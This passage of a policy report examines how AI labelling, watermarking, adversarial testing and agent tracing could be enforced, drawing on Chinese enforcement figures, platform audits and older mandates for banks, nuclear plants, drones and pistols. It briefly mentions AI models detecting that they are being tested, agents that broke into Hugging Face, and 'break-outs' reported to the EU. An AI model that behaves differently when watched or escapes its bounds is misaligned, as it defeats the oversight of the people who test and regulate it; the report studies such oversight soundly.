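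When a law relies on platforms to label AI content and penalizes them for missing labels but not for wrong ones, they have a reason to label or remove any content they are unsure about.

### What China's enforcement figures count

China's internet regulator has published several large totals, which count quite different things.

| Announced in 2026 | Accounts penalised | Items removed | What the figures cover |
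|---|---|---|---|
| February | 13,421 | Over 543,000 | AI content without labels, including fabricated stories and impersonation |
| 3 May | Over 98,000 | Not given | Missing sources, missing AI labels and unmarked fiction |
| 12 May | Over 68,000 | Over 520,000 | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos since January |
| September, first phase of a campaign | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million | Misuse of AI in general |
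| September, second phase | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million | Misuse of AI in general |

The February figures come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026), Yonnex Li calls the crackdown the first major enforcement action China had disclosed under the labelling rules, which were then five months old. The February total is the only one in the table that is mainly about missing labels. But the regulator's examples were deceptive posts, such as invented incidents, so the figures provide little evidence of whether anyone pursues an unlabelled but harmless cartoon.

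The two totals from May include problems other than AI labelling. Li Hongyang (2026), in *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing*, describes both unlabelled AI videos of dogs cooking and staged scenes of people mistreating delivery drivers, which needed no AI. Yicai Global (2026) reports the short-video figures and adds that in March regulators told 12 large platforms to test and improve their labelling tools.

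The largest enforcement figures come from a campaign against AI misuse that began in April. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists its targets, which include disinformation, harm to children, distortion of classic literature and low-grade "digital swill". Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports 5.61 million removals, a total that could include correctly labelled videos. It doesn't separate the campaign's phases, but the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives a figure for each. In the first phase, regulators also acted against more than 14,000 AI products.

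These totals don't measure how many people comply, because the regulator hasn't published the share of AI content that lacks a label. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that people in China made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025. Even if all 543,000 items removed in February were such clips, they would amount to about one in 3,700 of a year's output, and the proportion of the rest that had labels is unknown. A rise in removals could also mean either more violations or a more active regulator.

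An action in April is better evidence that the marking duty itself can be enforced, because it targeted the services rather than their users. Reuters reports that the regulator found labelling failures at three ByteDance services, Jimeng AI and the apps Jianying and Maoxiang. It ordered them to correct the failures, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible. It gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the penalties were large enough to matter. The labelling measures contain no penalties, so the regulator relied on the Cybersecurity Law and other rules. The action came almost eight months after the duty began.

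Korea has suspended fines. As of early December 2026, no authority in India, the EU or California appears to have announced a penalty for a missing mark.

### Audits of generators and platforms

Before the EU's labelling duty began, most image generators would have failed to meet it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used systems and found that 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking and only four had adequate labels for deepfakes.

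Large companies were doing much better by September 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) checked newly generated images and videos and found metadata identifying them as AI-generated in files from Meta, CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway. This doesn't show that the overall rate has risen from 38%, because these are some of the best-known generators, while the earlier sample of 50 included many smaller ones. Metadata is also the easiest mark to lose.

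The EU's Code of Practice on marking, a voluntary way to show compliance with Article 50, asks for two layers of marking, usually metadata and a hidden watermark. Google's detector found its SynthID watermark in an OpenAI image, a Runway image and a Gemini video, but not in files from Meta, CapCut, Grok or Adobe. Those companies might use other watermarks that Google's detector can't read. To check for the hidden watermark, an inspector would need a detector for every watermarking scheme.

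The EU and California expect companies to provide detectors, and many were late. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication on online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with enough traffic to fall under California's law. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven didn't appear to have one. Of the other six, only one company's detector recognised every image from its own generator. The missing detectors may not have breached EU law because of the grace period, but California's duty had already begun. Failure to provide a detector is one of the easiest breaches in this field to prove, because an official could gather the evidence with a web browser.

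Even a perfect mark does little good if the platform ignores it. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (about a third). Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
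|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The results depended on which tool made the file, which device uploaded it and which platform received it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. But Meta AI marked its images with a different metadata field, which Instagram sometimes recognised and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, so viewers on those three platforms saw no label.

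A regulator could fix much of this by specifying one format and making both sides support it. Article 50 requires marks to be "interoperable" as far as is technically feasible, which gives the AI Office a basis for insisting on a common format. The Office has less power over platforms. Both of Indicator's platform audits predate the EU and California duties, so they measure what companies did voluntarily. Repeating the audits in 2027, once California's platform duty applies, would be a much better test of the law.

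Indicator posted files that it knew to be AI-generated. Finding AI-generated files that other people have posted is harder. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* reports that only 23% of the AI posts in Instagram's top search results had labels, but the sample was 13 posts, which is small enough to mislead. It also found that TikTok users often put their own disclosures in long lists of hashtags, where few viewers would notice them.

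### Can an inspector check marked text?

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text by default, using a method based on Google's SynthID. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, fearing that the watermark would make the writing worse, damage computer code or identify them. A program that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, though nobody had shown that it worked. China's labelling measures prohibit offering tools for maliciously deleting marks. Under the EU's code, companies forbid removal in their terms of use.

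*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID on two open-weight models. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts caught 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose. On code, it reduced one model's correctness by up to three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's.

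Even a detector this weak could show an inspector whether a company is marking its chatbot's text. Suppose the inspector asks the chatbot for 1,000 answers of 400 tokens each. The detector will flag about 10 of them if the company isn't marking its text, and more than 500 if it is marking the text as described.

Marks are harder to detect in code. Nemecek and colleagues found that a marked piece of code scored higher than an unmarked one only about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An inspector could still detect that small difference clearly if they could compare 1,000 independent marked samples with 1,000 unmarked ones. At 55%, the gap would be almost four standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

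To run either test, the inspector needs the right detector and, for code, unmarked output from the same model as well. Only the company can supply them. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Article 50 doesn't require an independent audit or a common test, and that companies don't disclose whether they switch the watermark off for predictable text such as code. They want companies to release matching outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that gives a score rather than a yes or no. An authority that obtained these in confidence could settle most of the dispute about whether a company marks its text.

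Some gaps in labelling are intentional. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, for watermarking because a watermark can harm the quality of very short texts. Many social media posts and scam messages are shorter than that.

### Do open-weight and foreign generators escape?

The main objection to compulsory marking is that the people most likely to deceive will choose a generator that doesn't mark its output. They can run an open-weight model with the marking step deleted, or use a website in a country without such a law. Honest companies will then bear the cost of marking while fraudsters carry on as before.

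EU law leaves a gap for open-weight models. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover Article 50, so an open-source image app has to mark its output. But the marking duty applies only to providers of AI systems, as the European Commission explains. A developer that publishes only a model's weights may not be one, in which case the duty falls on whoever builds an app from those weights. Model developers can sign the code voluntarily, and Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models, has done so.

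By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for generators, but xAI, Midjourney and ByteDance had not. They still have to obey Article 50 if they offer their generators in the EU, and files from xAI's Grok and ByteDance's CapCut did carry AI metadata in the September test. A foreign company that wants millions of European or Californian customers has assets and a reputation there to protect. Labelling rules are harder to enforce against a small foreign website that has neither.

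Supporters of marking reply that the law can regulate such generators through the companies that distribute them. In China, app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have rechecked apps they had already listed, and regulators removed nine open-source datasets in the first phase of the 2026 campaign. From January 2027, California will forbid websites that offer models for download from knowingly hosting a generator that doesn't mark its output. A site such as Hugging Face could test popular image models before listing them. But it couldn't stop someone from downloading a compliant model and deleting the few lines of code that mark its output, and the word "knowingly" protects a site that hasn't checked its models.

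Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the labels are for. Suppose 90 of every 100 AI images come from generators that mark them, and platforms show half of those marks, so viewers see 45 labels. If every remaining generator started marking its images, viewers would see 50. If platforms instead showed 95% of the existing marks, viewers would see about 86. The true split is uncertain, but the audits suggest that platforms currently account for far more missing labels than open-weight models do. If the labels are meant to tell the public which everyday images are artificial, it is a minor problem that some generators don't mark their images.

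This is serious for fraud, because the ten unmarked images may include nearly all the dangerous ones. Good labelling could even help fraudsters, since viewers who are used to seeing labels on AI images may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with news headlines. People judged false headlines without warnings to be more accurate when other false headlines carried them. Labels that say only "AI-generated" therefore need some public explanation that a missing label does not prove that a picture is real. Banks and courts should keep checking the source of a picture in other ways.

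### What a duty to trace models or agents would add

None of the five laws requires a company to disclose which earlier model its own model came from. California comes closest, since its hidden mark must include the generator's name and version. But a start-up that copies and renames another company's model can put its own product name in the mark. China's mark identifies the service that produced the content, and India's identifies the tool. The EU requires only that others can detect that the content is artificial. Anthropic states that Claude's watermark can't be traced to a person, an organisation or a conversation. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders can't confirm this, because a company could secretly give each customer a different watermarking key.

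A lineage law would require anyone offering a modified model to state which model they started from and how much computing power they used to modify it. The AI Office could use this information to decide who has to test the modified model. Download sites could help enforce the rule by refusing any model whose parent field is blank. A company that had copied a model would probably lie, but comparing the weights could often expose the lie, unless the company had copied the model by distillation.

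The laws do even less to trace agents. Uuk reports the Commission's view that the AI Act's existing definitions cover agents, which are not a separate category. An agent that deals with people must tell them it is an AI. A customer harassed by a retention agent would therefore learn that she is arguing with an AI, but not who is behind it.

A law on agent attribution could require each message an agent sends to carry an identifier that leads to the hosting company. The company would keep the account holder's name and release it only under a legal order. Email services and websites could check for the identifier, much as Weibo checks a video's metadata. The customer's lawyer would then need to make only one request, to the hosting company. This requirement would have done little against the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they had no reason to identify themselves.

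Requiring AI agents to identify themselves could also reduce people's privacy. A website that wanted to turn away unidentified agents would have to tell them apart from people, and the simplest way is to make everyone prove who they are. A legislature could avoid most of this privacy loss by starting with agents that send marketing messages. EU law already requires such messages to make clear on whose behalf they are sent, so an identifier would add a way to check this without ending anonymous browsing.

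## What do older mandates for hostile testing and tracing teach?

Laws outside AI already require both adversarial testing and tracing. Large European banks must hire people to break into their computer systems, and American nuclear plants have had to defend against mock attacks every three years for two decades. Most drones in American airspace must broadcast an identifier. In 2007 California passed a law requiring new pistols to stamp a code on every cartridge they fire, but no shop in the state has yet sold such a pistol.

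### Breaking into a bank

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. All but the smallest must test their important computer systems every year. A selected group must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Skilled testers attack the live systems a firm's customers use, imitating the criminals or hostile states most likely to target it.

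The supervisor decides which firms are in the group. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) provides a default list, which includes systemically important banks, the largest insurers and stock exchanges, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. The supervisor can excuse a firm on the list or add another. A bank therefore can't decide for itself that the rule doesn't cover it, as New York City's employers could with the audit law.

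A test begins when the supervisor notifies the bank, which then has six months to submit a document listing the functions to be attacked, such as card payments. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and how, including which employees' passwords are for sale online. The bank chooses at least three of the firm's attack scenarios, and the testers get at least 12 weeks to carry them out. The bank's security staff aren't told about the test, because they would be more alert than usual if they knew.

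If the attackers get stuck, the few employees who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to the internal network. Without this help, a strong outer defence could hide a weak inner one. SecureBio needed a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers for the same reason.

The rules require an external attack team to have a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Its members must have worked on at least five earlier assignments between them. A bank can use its own staff if the supervisor agrees, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. The eurozone's most significant banks must always use outsiders.

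Afterwards the attackers and defenders replay the attack together. The bank sends the supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the fix and who is responsible for making it. The supervisor then issues an attestation that the test met the requirements, listing the dates, the functions tested, the number of days the attack lasted and the documents the supervisor examined. The attestation doesn't have to state whether the attackers got in, so a bank whose defences failed in the first week can receive the same one as a bank that kept the attackers out for twelve weeks.

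DORA's most useful lesson for AI is that officials can judge the quality of a test before it begins. The supervisor approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan in advance, and can stop the bank from hiring testers who don't qualify. If the supervisor thinks a plan is too weak, they can refuse to approve it, and the bank has to improve it before the attack can start. An official then follows each test and gets weekly updates. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission would have to prove after the fact that a developer's testing fell short of the state of the art.

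Approval in advance has a drawback, since a supervisor who has approved a bad plan can hardly punish the bank for following it. It also requires officials who can recognise a bad plan. Europe's central banks had practice because DORA's method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework they had used since 2018, mostly voluntarily. DORA doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the tests have made the banks.

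### Attacking a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, requires each plant to be able to defeat a defined enemy, the "design basis threat". The NRC specifies this enemy's equipment and tactics but keeps the details secret. Since 2005 a federal statute has required the NRC to test every plant against this threat at least once every three years, using mock attacks called force-on-force exercises.

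The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the exercises held in 2025. Inspectors first visited each plant to look for weaknesses, then wrote attack scenarios with help from US special forces. On a later visit, a mock adversary force tried to reach a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. Electronic gear simulated gunfire, and a separate shift of guards protected the plant during the exercise.

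In 2025 the plants and one nuclear fuel facility defended themselves effectively in 30 of 33 exercises. One result was marginal and two were ineffective. An ineffective result generally means that the attackers simulated destroying the whole target set. In 2023, the NRC counted 33 effective exercises out of 35. The NRC gave all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 its mildest rating, "very low" significance. A plant with that rating has to correct the problem but faces no further action.

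This is a surprisingly mild response to a simulated meltdown, given that the NRC can suspend or revoke a licence. NRC staff argue in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that time-outs and simulations can distort a result, and that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" have encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. They proposed dropping the labels, and the commissioners agreed that results should be used to learn from weaknesses. The annual count of failures, one of the few results the public can see, will probably disappear as well.

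### When the guards' employer supplied the attackers

Until 2001 the attackers were often guards from the plant they were attacking. The NRC wanted a more professional force but left it to the industry to provide one. In 2004 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. At those plants, Wackenhut's attackers could make its guards look good by losing on purpose.

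Wackenhut and the institute promised that the attackers' manager would report to the chief executive instead of the head of the guard division, that some attackers would come from rival companies, and that nobody would attack their own plant. In *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), the NRC's Office of the Inspector General called these steps reasonable and thought that NRC inspectors could probably spot a rigged exercise. But it also found that nobody could guarantee a complete separation between the attackers and the guards. The promises were voluntary, so the NRC couldn't enforce them, and the institute admitted that it had no way to check who the attackers' manager reported to.

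Information about a test could also leak. *Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a lapse in protecting the plan for one mock attack. The lapse may have improved the guards' performance.

The NRC could have employed its own attackers. The inspector general estimated that this would take about 40 full-time staff, and the NRC's chairman thought that hiring and training them could take up to a year. The industry also objected that any permanent team would become skilled enough to exceed the design basis threat. This was a fair legal point, since plants have to defeat only the enemy the NRC has defined, but real attackers may be more capable than that.

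According to the NRC, the number of exercises it leads at each plant in a three-year cycle fell from three to two in 2014 and to one in January 2026, when it also began observing one of the plant's own exercises more closely. In February, NRC staff proposed returning to two, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack. A plant that would lose a quarter of all attacks has a 75% chance of passing one exercise but a 56% chance of passing two.

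The commissioners kept the number of exercises at one. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will stop leading exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028 and will only observe one that the plant runs itself. This goes further than the staff recommended, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). When the NRC observes plant-run exercises today, it doesn't use its independent attackers, its standard equipment or its own scenarios.

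In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), nuclear safety expert Edwin Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and argues that they will violate the statute because of the conflicts of interest. The case for the change is that plants have improved over two decades and now seldom fail. The commissioners also told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but a decline will be harder to notice when each plant designs its own test. According to the staff's background paper, exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't find in security plans.

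The statute sets how often the exercises take place but lets the NRC decide what is "necessary and appropriate" to prevent conflicts of interest. The three-year interval is still in place, but the tests are no longer independent. A legislature that wants independent attacks on AI models should therefore specify in the statute who chooses the attackers and who writes the scenarios.

### A number plate for drones

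The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted its Remote ID rule in 2021. It covers nearly all drones that need registration, including most that weigh over 250 grams. During flight, the drone must broadcast an identifying number, its location and the location of its control station, using a radio signal that an ordinary phone nearby can pick up. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which sends the take-off point instead of the control station's location.

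A drone's identification signal includes a number but not the pilot's name. The FAA keeps the registration records that link the number to an owner, and police have to ask for them. An identifier for AI agents could work in much the same way. Drone owners still objected on privacy grounds, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2022, reasoning that people who fly drones in open air can't ordinarily expect the drones' location to be private.

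Pilots were due to start complying with the FAA's Remote ID rule for drones in September 2023, but the FAA announced that it would generally not enforce the rule against them for another six months. Many pilots couldn't get a broadcast module, and the FAA had approved few of the special sites where people can fly without one. The rule was easier to enforce against manufacturers, because each one has to declare to the FAA that its drones comply, and a new drone must be unable to take off if its Remote ID isn't working. Most pilots who buy a new drone therefore comply without doing anything, just as most users of a large image generator do.

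Police use was the weaker part of Remote ID. A 2024 GAO report found that state, local and tribal police knew little about the system or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was building a way for them to look up a drone's registration but had no firm plan or timetable for releasing it. GAO recommended that the FAA set one and produce guidance for police.

The FAA put a tracing duty on hundreds of thousands of drone owners before the people most likely to need a trace could easily get one. A law on AI agents could fail in the same way. If every harassing message carried an identifier but the local police had never heard of the scheme, the identifier wouldn't help the customer. The lookup service and police training should be ready before the duty begins.

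Remote ID also does little against a smuggler who builds a drone without it. But it helps police separate careless pilots from the rest, since a drone that flies over an airport without broadcasting is suspicious in itself. This works only if nearly all lawful drones broadcast. Similarly, a missing AI label won't mean much until nearly all AI images carry one.

### The pistol that nobody made

Microstamping uses a laser to engrave a tiny code on a pistol's firing pin or another internal part. When the pistol fires, the part presses the code into the cartridge case, which usually falls to the ground. Police who find it can read the pistol's make, model and serial number, then look up the buyer. The buyer may not be the culprit, because the pistol could have been stolen or resold, just as the account name behind an AI agent may not identify the culprit.

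California's 2007 law required new models of semi-automatic pistol to stamp the code from two places. The requirement was to take effect in 2010, but only once the state's Department of Justice had certified that no patent prevented manufacturers from using the technique. The inventor was willing to let the patent lapse, but according to a 2012 report in *The New York Times*, a gun-rights group paid a $555 fee to keep it in force, which was much cheaper than a lawsuit. The department issued the certificate in May 2013.

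That certificate settled who could use the technique but not how well it worked. A 2008 study at the University of California, Davis had found that the codes were legible from some guns but much less so from others, and advised against a mandate for all semi-automatic pistols without more testing. Manufacturers said they couldn't comply, but supporters of the law accused them of being unwilling to. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't strike down the law merely because compliance was impossible.

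The law exempted models already on the state's list of approved handguns, so manufacturers kept selling those and stopped introducing new ones. Smith & Wesson and Ruger said publicly in 2014 that they were doing this. For about ten years, California approved no new semi-automatic designs apart from minor variations on listed ones. The list shrank from nearly 1,300 handguns to roughly 800, and the law had still not produced any traceable cartridges.

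In 2023 a federal judge blocked the requirement under the Second Amendment, and new models without microstamping began to appear on the list. The legislature then replaced it with a law that reversed the order, requiring the Department of Justice to decide whether microstamping was viable before dealers had to comply. The department found it viable in March 2025, and from 2028 any new semi-automatic pistol that dealers sell must be a microstamping model. If that date holds, the duty will take effect 21 years after the original law.

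The lesson for AI is that a neutral party should test a tracing technique before a legislature sets the deadline. Image marking would pass for everyday use, because large generators already mark their images, but a reliable identifier for every agent on the internet might not. Exempting old models is less dangerous for AI than it was for pistols, since two-year-old chatbots hardly sell, whereas ten-year-old pistols still do. However, an AI developer could respond to an impossible duty by staying out of the market altogether.

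### The four mandates compared

| | Bank tests | Nuclear exercises | Drone Remote ID | Pistol microstamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known population of duty-holders | Yes, the supervisor selects them | Yes, every licensed plant | Manufacturers yes, pilots only if they register | Yes, manufacturers and dealers |
| Standing supervisor | Financial authorities | NRC | FAA, but police do much of the tracing | State Department of Justice |
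| Agreed threat scenario | Written for each bank and approved | Design basis threat | None | None |
| Technique ready when the duty began | Yes, after years of voluntary use | Yes, NRC exercises date from 1982 | Mostly, but modules were scarce | Disputed |
| Licence that can be lost | Yes | Yes | Commercial pilots only | A new model can be refused approval |

The microstamping law shows that being able to identify every manufacturer and keep every non-compliant new model out of shops isn't enough when the technique is in doubt. The state could do both, and it still got no microstamped pistols. Remote ID's technique mostly worked, but the FAA could not watch every park and relied on police who weren't prepared.

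An agreed threat scenario matters mainly for testing, because it gives officials a standard for judging tests. A plant that passes has defeated a specified attacker in one exercise. AI developers each write their own threat models, so two companies can both report a pass after facing very different attackers. A regulator could write a common threat model, such as a skilled criminal with a month, $10,000 and help from an open-weight model. The regulator would need to revise it often, because the help such a criminal can get from AI keeps improving.

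### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Banks and nuclear plants need a licence before they can operate, so the supervisor knows who they are and has power over them before any dispute begins. AI developers don't need a licence to train or release a model in the EU or the United States. The closest equivalent is China's registration of public chatbots.

The companies that make the most capable AI models are even fewer than the large banks on DORA's list, so a regulator could assign an official to each one. It could not do the same for the companies and individuals who modify open-weight models or run agents. Like drone pilots, many of them have never registered with anyone. Lawmakers can therefore borrow much more from DORA for a testing mandate aimed at the largest developers than for an attribution mandate for agents.

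Speed is a bigger obstacle. A bank's core systems may last for decades, and a reactor's layout changes little between inspections, but supervisors testing OpenAI every three years from December 2023 would have examined GPT-4 and then nothing until GPT-6.2 Astra. A single bank test can also take about 60 weeks: six months for the scope, about four weeks for intelligence, 12 for the attack, up to ten for the replay and eight for the summary. SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. A regulator could keep DORA's advance approval, but it would have to approve a developer's standing test plan once and then require a test of each major release under that plan.

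Tests of AI systems are also harder to keep secret. A bank can keep a test from its security staff by telling only a handful of people. An AI model may detect from the scenario itself that it is being tested, which a confidentiality agreement can't prevent.

Banks also have more reason than AI developers to want a hard test, because a successful thief takes money from the bank. When someone uses a model to attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients. Developers therefore have less reason to hire the best attackers they can find, so the supervisor's veto over testers matters more in AI than in banking.

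Older tracing mandates rely heavily on physical location. A drone's pilot is usually within a few kilometres of it, so an officer who receives the drone's signal can go and talk to them. An AI agent, by contrast, can run on a rented server in another country, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can start a thousand more agents.

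## What staff, access and independence would an enforcer need?

Bank supervisors can follow a simulated attack on a bank closely because each selected bank usually undergoes only one every three years. If an authority supervised 15 AI developers, each with four major releases a year, it would have 60 releases a year to deal with. The number it could examine properly would depend on its staff and on what developers had to show them, and whether it acted on their findings would depend partly on who could overrule it.

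### The work and the skills it takes

Enforcement starts well before any testing, because officials first have to find out which companies the mandate covers, and it may end in court years later.

| Task | Skills | Computing power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find who owes the duty | Knowledge of AI chips and data centres | Little | Hardware records and public sources |
| Read test reports | Experts on each risk, and staff who track deadlines | Little | Reports, test plans and logs |
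| Rerun tests | Red-teamers, biologists, security specialists, software engineers | A lot, if officials run the model themselves | Versions with and without safeguards |
| Investigate incidents | Digital forensics and interviewing | Enough to search millions of transcripts | Unaltered logs, computer systems and staff |
| Litigate | Lawyers, and experts who can explain the evidence | Little | Evidence that officials can show the company and a court |

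The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants, covers nearly all the staff an enforcer would need. The Commission seeks people who know about subjects including red-teaming, chip supply chains, biological risks and loss of control, as well as operations staff to keep track of companies' answers and flag missed deadlines. The operations posts matter because enforcement of New York City's hiring law failed at this kind of administration.

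The requirements for lawyers look modest. *Make a difference* (2026), a European Commission vacancy for a legal officer, requires at least two years' relevant experience with a master's degree in law, or three with a bachelor's. A developer facing a $1.5 billion fine will hire lawyers with ten times that experience. The Commission's Legal Service would argue the case in court, but it would rely on a file that the junior officers helped to build.

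An enforcer could spend less on computing power than on testers. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 2 terabytes of memory. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips holds about 1.5 terabytes, so officials would need two servers. At $4 per chip per hour, running the 16 chips nonstop for four weeks would cost about $43,000. Five testers would cost about $125,000 over the same period, if each costs $250,000 a year and has 40 productive weeks. Tests with large teams of AI agents could cost much more.

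Security is the harder problem. A copy of the weights on a government server gives thieves a second place to steal them from, so a developer could reasonably object to handing one over. Officials can avoid this risk by testing on the developer's machines with its logging switched off, as the EU's rules allow.

### What each level of access reveals

Officials can start by opening an ordinary customer account, which needs nobody's permission. They should use another name, because a developer that recognises an official's account could quietly give it a more cautious version of the model. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars until 2015, using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

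| Access | What an official can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Whether known attacks work, and whether outputs carry marks | What the model can do behind its filters |
| Version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities that the filters conceal | Whether the model is holding back |
| Written reasoning, and permission to train the model further | Remarks about being tested, and abilities that a little training brings out | Anything the model doesn't write out |
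| Weights | Whether the tested model is the one on sale, which model it came from, and internal signs that it recognises tests | How the developer tested it |
| Logs and internal records | Who tested the model, for how long and with what results, and what its agents did | Why managers decided as they did |
| Staff interviews | Who knew about a problem, and why they released the model anyway | Whatever staff don't know or won't admit |

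The weights, often treated as the deepest level of access, contain no record of how long anyone tested the model. An official enforcing a process duty may therefore learn more from time sheets. The weights matter more for finding a dangerous ability that the developer missed, or for proving that a start-up copied its model.

The European Commission can already demand most of what the table lists. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

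Hungary wants to go further and put EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. Placing two officials at each of 15 developers would take 30 people. They would see decisions that never appear in a report. For example, when OpenAI's staff decided in June 2026 that an evaluation didn't need to stop, a resident official could have asked why.

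But access alone doesn't show whether a company has complied because, as Martino Lena points out, developers still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe. An official could watch a team decide to stop testing and still have no standard for judging whether it stopped too early.

### Who works for the enforcers now

In July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit evaluating the most capable models had 36 staff. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a later Czech news item, mistakenly gave 36 as the size of the enforcement team for the whole EU, which is larger.

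The Commission's own figures are better evidence. Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier in the year that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, more than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The Office's regulation and compliance unit also enforces the Act, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units' combined staff at 71. Departures or a different way of counting might explain the gap between 36 and "over 40", but the gap makes little practical difference.

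| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all units | Over 140 in 2026 | Began with €46.5 million |
| Its safety and compliance units | 71 in summer 2026 | Part of the Office's budget |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 outside experts | Part of the Commission's budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 150 in late 2024 | About $80 million a year |
| CAISSI | About 40 at most (estimate) | $10 million a year |

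The British staff figure comes from Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who was complaining that the AI Office had only about 85 people, around 30 of them implementing the Act. The American budget comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, as does the comparison that gives the British budget. The report gives no headcount for CAISSI, but $10 million would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

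The British institute also started with more money, £100 million compared with the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article also found that at least two people had left the Office for the institute in 2025. The top post in the Office's AI safety unit stayed vacant from the Office's creation in June 2024 until the following year, according to MLex.

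The Commission is trying to add staff. In 2025 it planned to hire 53 more people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The 2026 call for applicants offers about 40 posts during 2027. The Associated Press's figure of 38 extra staff probably refers to the same posts. Some may never be filled, because the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel recruitment once it knows its budget.

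The employment terms are a weakness. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can't take the total beyond six. Applicants must pass a general EU selection test, and those hired at the higher grade serve nine months' probation. Applicants must also be EU citizens, which rules out many of the people who have done this work in London and San Francisco. A specialist on a one-year contract also has good reason to think about their next employer, which may well be a company they are supervising.

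Outside experts fill part of the gap. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel serve two-year terms (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). They helped write the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-outs. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). If each member gives two days a month, the panel adds the equivalent of about seven full-time officials. The Office can also buy help. In July 2025, it offered contracts worth €9 million for monitoring systemic risks (Werner, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025).

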